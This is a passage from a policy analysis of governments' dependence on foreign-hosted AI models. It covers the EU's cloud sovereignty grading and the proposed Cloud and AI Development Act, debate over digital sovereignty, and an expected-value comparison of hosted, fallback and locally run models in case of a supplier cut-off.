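Someone may still have a copy of the key, or an unencrypted backup. A drill should therefore begin with a search for copies and end with an outsider trying to read the data. Deletion should also leave proof, because four years after Kabul fell, people still disagreed about whether the Americans had erased the Afghan security forces' biometric records. If deletion is fast, a panicking official could erase a population register in a false alarm. Requiring two officials to approve it reduces that risk,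 but could block a necessary deletion if one of them has already fled.

**Guarantees.** Gupta proposes that contracts forbid suppliers from withdrawing a service unilaterally during a conflict and require them to disclose significant changes in a model's capability or accuracy. Such clauses bind the company but not its government, so Anthropic could not have refused the June order by citing its contracts. A treaty would bind the government, but states have violated bilateral alliance treaties at a rate of about 2.7% a year. A guarantee mainly deters cut-offs that would be merely convenient, because a government faces consequences for breaking a public promise.

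### How the EU grades cloud services

The European Union has tried to turn several of these concerns into a score. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) grades a cloud service in two ways. The first is a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL, for each of eight objectives:

| Level | Which law applies | Who controls the service |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Non-EU law only | Non-EU parties, exclusively |
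| SEAL-1 | EU law formally, but hard to enforce | Non-EU parties, exclusively |
| SEAL-2 | EU law, enforceable | Non-EU parties, indirectly |
| SEAL-3 | EU law, enforceable | EU parties mostly, non-EU parties marginally |
| SEAL-4 | EU law only | EU parties, completely |

A public buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects any bid that falls below one of them. If the recipient in the air-surveillance example were an EU state whose ally was outside the EU, its hosted model would probably be at SEAL-0 or SEAL-1.

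Buyers use the second grade, a percentage, to rank the bids that pass. For each objective, they divide the points a service earns by the maximum and multiply by a weight, then they add up the results. Supply chain has the largest weight, 20%. Strategic, operational and technological sovereignty count for 15% each; law, data and security for 10% each; and environmental sustainability for 5%.

The percentage alone would be misleading. A provider that scored zero on law and full marks on everything else would still get 90%, even though a foreign court might be able to order it to hand over everything. The minimum levels are meant to exclude such a bid. The Commission says it gave law and security low weights because other tender rules already cover them.

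Another factor in the framework is whether a service could keep running securely after someone demanded its suspension. It is one of six factors under strategic sovereignty, so it would make up 2.5% of the total score if the six were weighted equally. A government that mainly fears a cut-off should look at this factor separately.

The Commission has used the framework in one large purchase so far. In April 2026 it awarded a €180 million contract to four providers after scoring bids on 48 criteria, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). The Commission encourages other organisations to use the framework, but they don't have to.

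A separate proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would put a similar system into law. National governments would assess how much sovereignty each public service needs, and the Commission would keep a register of graded cloud services, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* says that the suspension of Anthropic's models nine days later did more for the sovereignty agenda than any publicity could have. The act was still a proposal on 18 November, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

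The act has four "Union assurance levels" of its own, which differ from the SEAL levels. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that it would largely preserve the status quo:

- About 70% of public-sector activities would fall under the lowest level.
- The second level would still admit "sovereign" clouds that involve the big American providers.
- The third generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could exempt countries it considers trustworthy.
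- The assessment covers software and leaves out hardware.

The last omission is surprising because the Commission's own purchasing framework gives the supply chain more weight than any other factor. A service could reach a high level under the act and still depend on chips that the US government can stop companies from selling.

*Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, from ICLE, an American law and economics centre, supports reducing dependence but argues that the highest levels require a degree of insulation from foreign law, ownership and supply chains that Europe can't realistically get for the AI it most needs. Both criticisms could be right. If the top level is out of reach and the lower ones admit nearly everyone, the grades will change little.

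### The argument over sovereignty

European advocates of sovereignty want control over essential technologies and a larger technology industry of their own. In Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), members of the European Parliament gave both reasons for supporting the act. The two aims can conflict, because a subsidised European company may create jobs without being ready to replace an American service in a crisis. A ministry may also be able to protect itself with a cheap standby system that creates no new industry.

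Governments have been more hesitant. The Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026), written before the June order, describes a debate that was evenly divided until recently. Some European experts wanted to break away from the dominant American companies, while others, including most EU governments, pointed to the lack of local alternatives and were reluctant to discriminate against those companies. Chatham House finds that countries around the world are now more willing to pay extra, or accept less mature technology, to reduce their dependence.

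The US State Department opposes this trend. On 18 February 2026 it reportedly sent its diplomats a cable telling them to resist foreign rules on data sovereignty (Görgen, 2026, *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty*). It claimed that such rules raise costs, weaken cybersecurity and limit AI services.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, makes the case at more length in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He imagines forty governments each building a national cloud and a national model in markets too small to support either, and copying last year's technology while American companies develop its successor. He recommends that countries buy from trusted partners and build something new on top. He argues that the United States did this with 5G when it bought radio equipment from allies instead of creating its own manufacturer.

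Helberg is probably right that forty national copies of the best models would waste a lot of money. But his argument is about prosperity, and a country that relies on a foreign model can become richer while also becoming more vulnerable if that model is withdrawn. Reiners points out that Helberg doesn't address why Europeans want sovereignty. The 5G example is also less reassuring for a small state than for the United States, which could have retaliated severely against any ally that withheld parts.

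Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for mutual dependence. Gupta quotes a calculation by Leicht and his colleague Sam Winter-Levy that the United States and China employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers and have 90% of its computing power. Few other states can match that. But a state that supplies something American AI companies need gives Washington a reason not to cut it off. The obvious example is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips.

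Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, warns that the dependence may be one-sided. American pressure would also work faster, which strengthens his warning. If Europe stopped selling chip-making machines, American companies would still have the chips they had already bought, and might not feel a shortage for months or years, too late to affect the crisis. A European hospital or air force could lose its hosted model within hours.

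The EU protected its leverage when it joined Pax Silica. Reiners reports that France lifted its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on goods such as ASML's machines. Washington gave no assurance about European access to chips and models. Reiners wants it to guarantee that access, because European fear of a "kill switch" undermines Washington's plan for an American-led alternative to Chinese AI. He expects Europeans who want independence from Washington to be tempted by cheap Chinese open-weight models, even though they increasingly distrust Chinese technology.

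An American guarantee would be easy to announce, but the government that issued it could revoke it, and Lutnick reserved the right to restore the June restrictions. The guarantee would be more credible if Congress made it law, and if it required notice before any cut-off except in a defined emergency and named who decides what counts as an emergency. Washington is unlikely to give up the power to cut off access entirely, since it might need to stop an allied government's successor from using the same models.

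### Comparing three options over ten years

The recipient in the air-surveillance example can compare its main choices. The 2% annual chance of a cut-off assumed earlier amounts to 18.3% over the ten-year contract. The values below are illustrative and could be read as millions of dollars.

- The hosted model is worth 1,000 over the contract, but a cut-off would cost 600. Its expected value is 1,000 − 0.183 × 600, or 890.
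- A fallback costs 50 and reduces the loss in a cut-off to 150. The hosted model with a fallback is worth 1,000 − 50 − 0.183 × 150, or 923.
- An open-weight model run at home is worth 850, because chips, engineers and slightly lower quality cost 150. A cut-off by the supplier doesn't affect it.

Hosting with a fallback comes out best. The result changes with the chance of a cut-off:

| Chance of a cut-off in ten years | Hosted | Hosted with fallback | Run at home |
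|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 940 | 935 | 850 |
| 18.3% | 890 | 923 | 850 |
| 40% | 760 | 890 | 850 |
| 70% | 580 | 845 | 850 |

The fallback is worth buying when the chance of a cut-off over ten years exceeds the fallback's cost divided by the loss it prevents, which is 50/450, or about 11% (roughly 1.2% a year). The local model beats hosting with a fallback only when that chance is above 67%, or more than 10% a year. Between those limits, hosting with a fallback is the best choice, so the recipient doesn't need a precise forecast. If it used the 2.7% annual rate at which alliances have been violated, which gives 24% over ten years, it would still choose hosting with a fallback.

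The result depends more on whether the fallback works. If the recipient never rehearses the fallback and it has only a 50% chance of working in a cut-off, the option is worth 881, less than hosting with no fallback. The fallback has to work in at least 61% of cut-offs to repay its cost.

The result is also sensitive to the cost of running a model domestically. If the recipient could cut that cost from 150 to below 77 by sharing chips and engineers with other ministries, the local model would be the best choice. Open-weight models are only three months behind, so most of the cost is probably hardware and staff, and sharing these could lower it substantially.

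The comparison leaves out secrecy. With a hosted model, the supplier sees the recipient's radar tracks and intercepted messages every day, even if it never cuts off access. If the recipient values keeping these private at more than about 73, it should run the model at home.

War could lower the value of either option. Suppose one cut-off in ten coincides with an attack and causes a loss of 5,000 instead of 600. The average loss rises to 1,040, and hosting without a fallback is worth 810, less than the local model. A fallback that still prevented three quarters of the loss would keep the hosted option ahead, at 902. But the neighbour could bomb a data centre in the recipient's country. If the chance of war over the decade is 9.6%, the chance that a war destroys the centre is 60% and the resulting loss is 600, the local model's value falls by about 35.

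In an expected-value calculation, a certain loss of 110 is also equivalent to an 18.3% chance of losing 600. A government that could not survive the larger loss should pay more for protection than this calculation implies. Protection may also make a cut-off less likely, because an ally has less to gain from threatening a recipient that can manage without its support.

Suppose the recipient's government has a 9.6% chance of being overthrown within ten years, and the ally would lose 1,000 if hostile new rulers had their own copy of the model. The ally's expected loss from a local model is then 96. If the recipient values secrecy at 100, it prefers the local model by about 27. Both governments would gain if the recipient gave up the local model in return for a lower price, a notice period or stricter limits on reading its requests, as long as the offer was worth more than 27 to the recipient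 and the ally lost less than 96 by making it.
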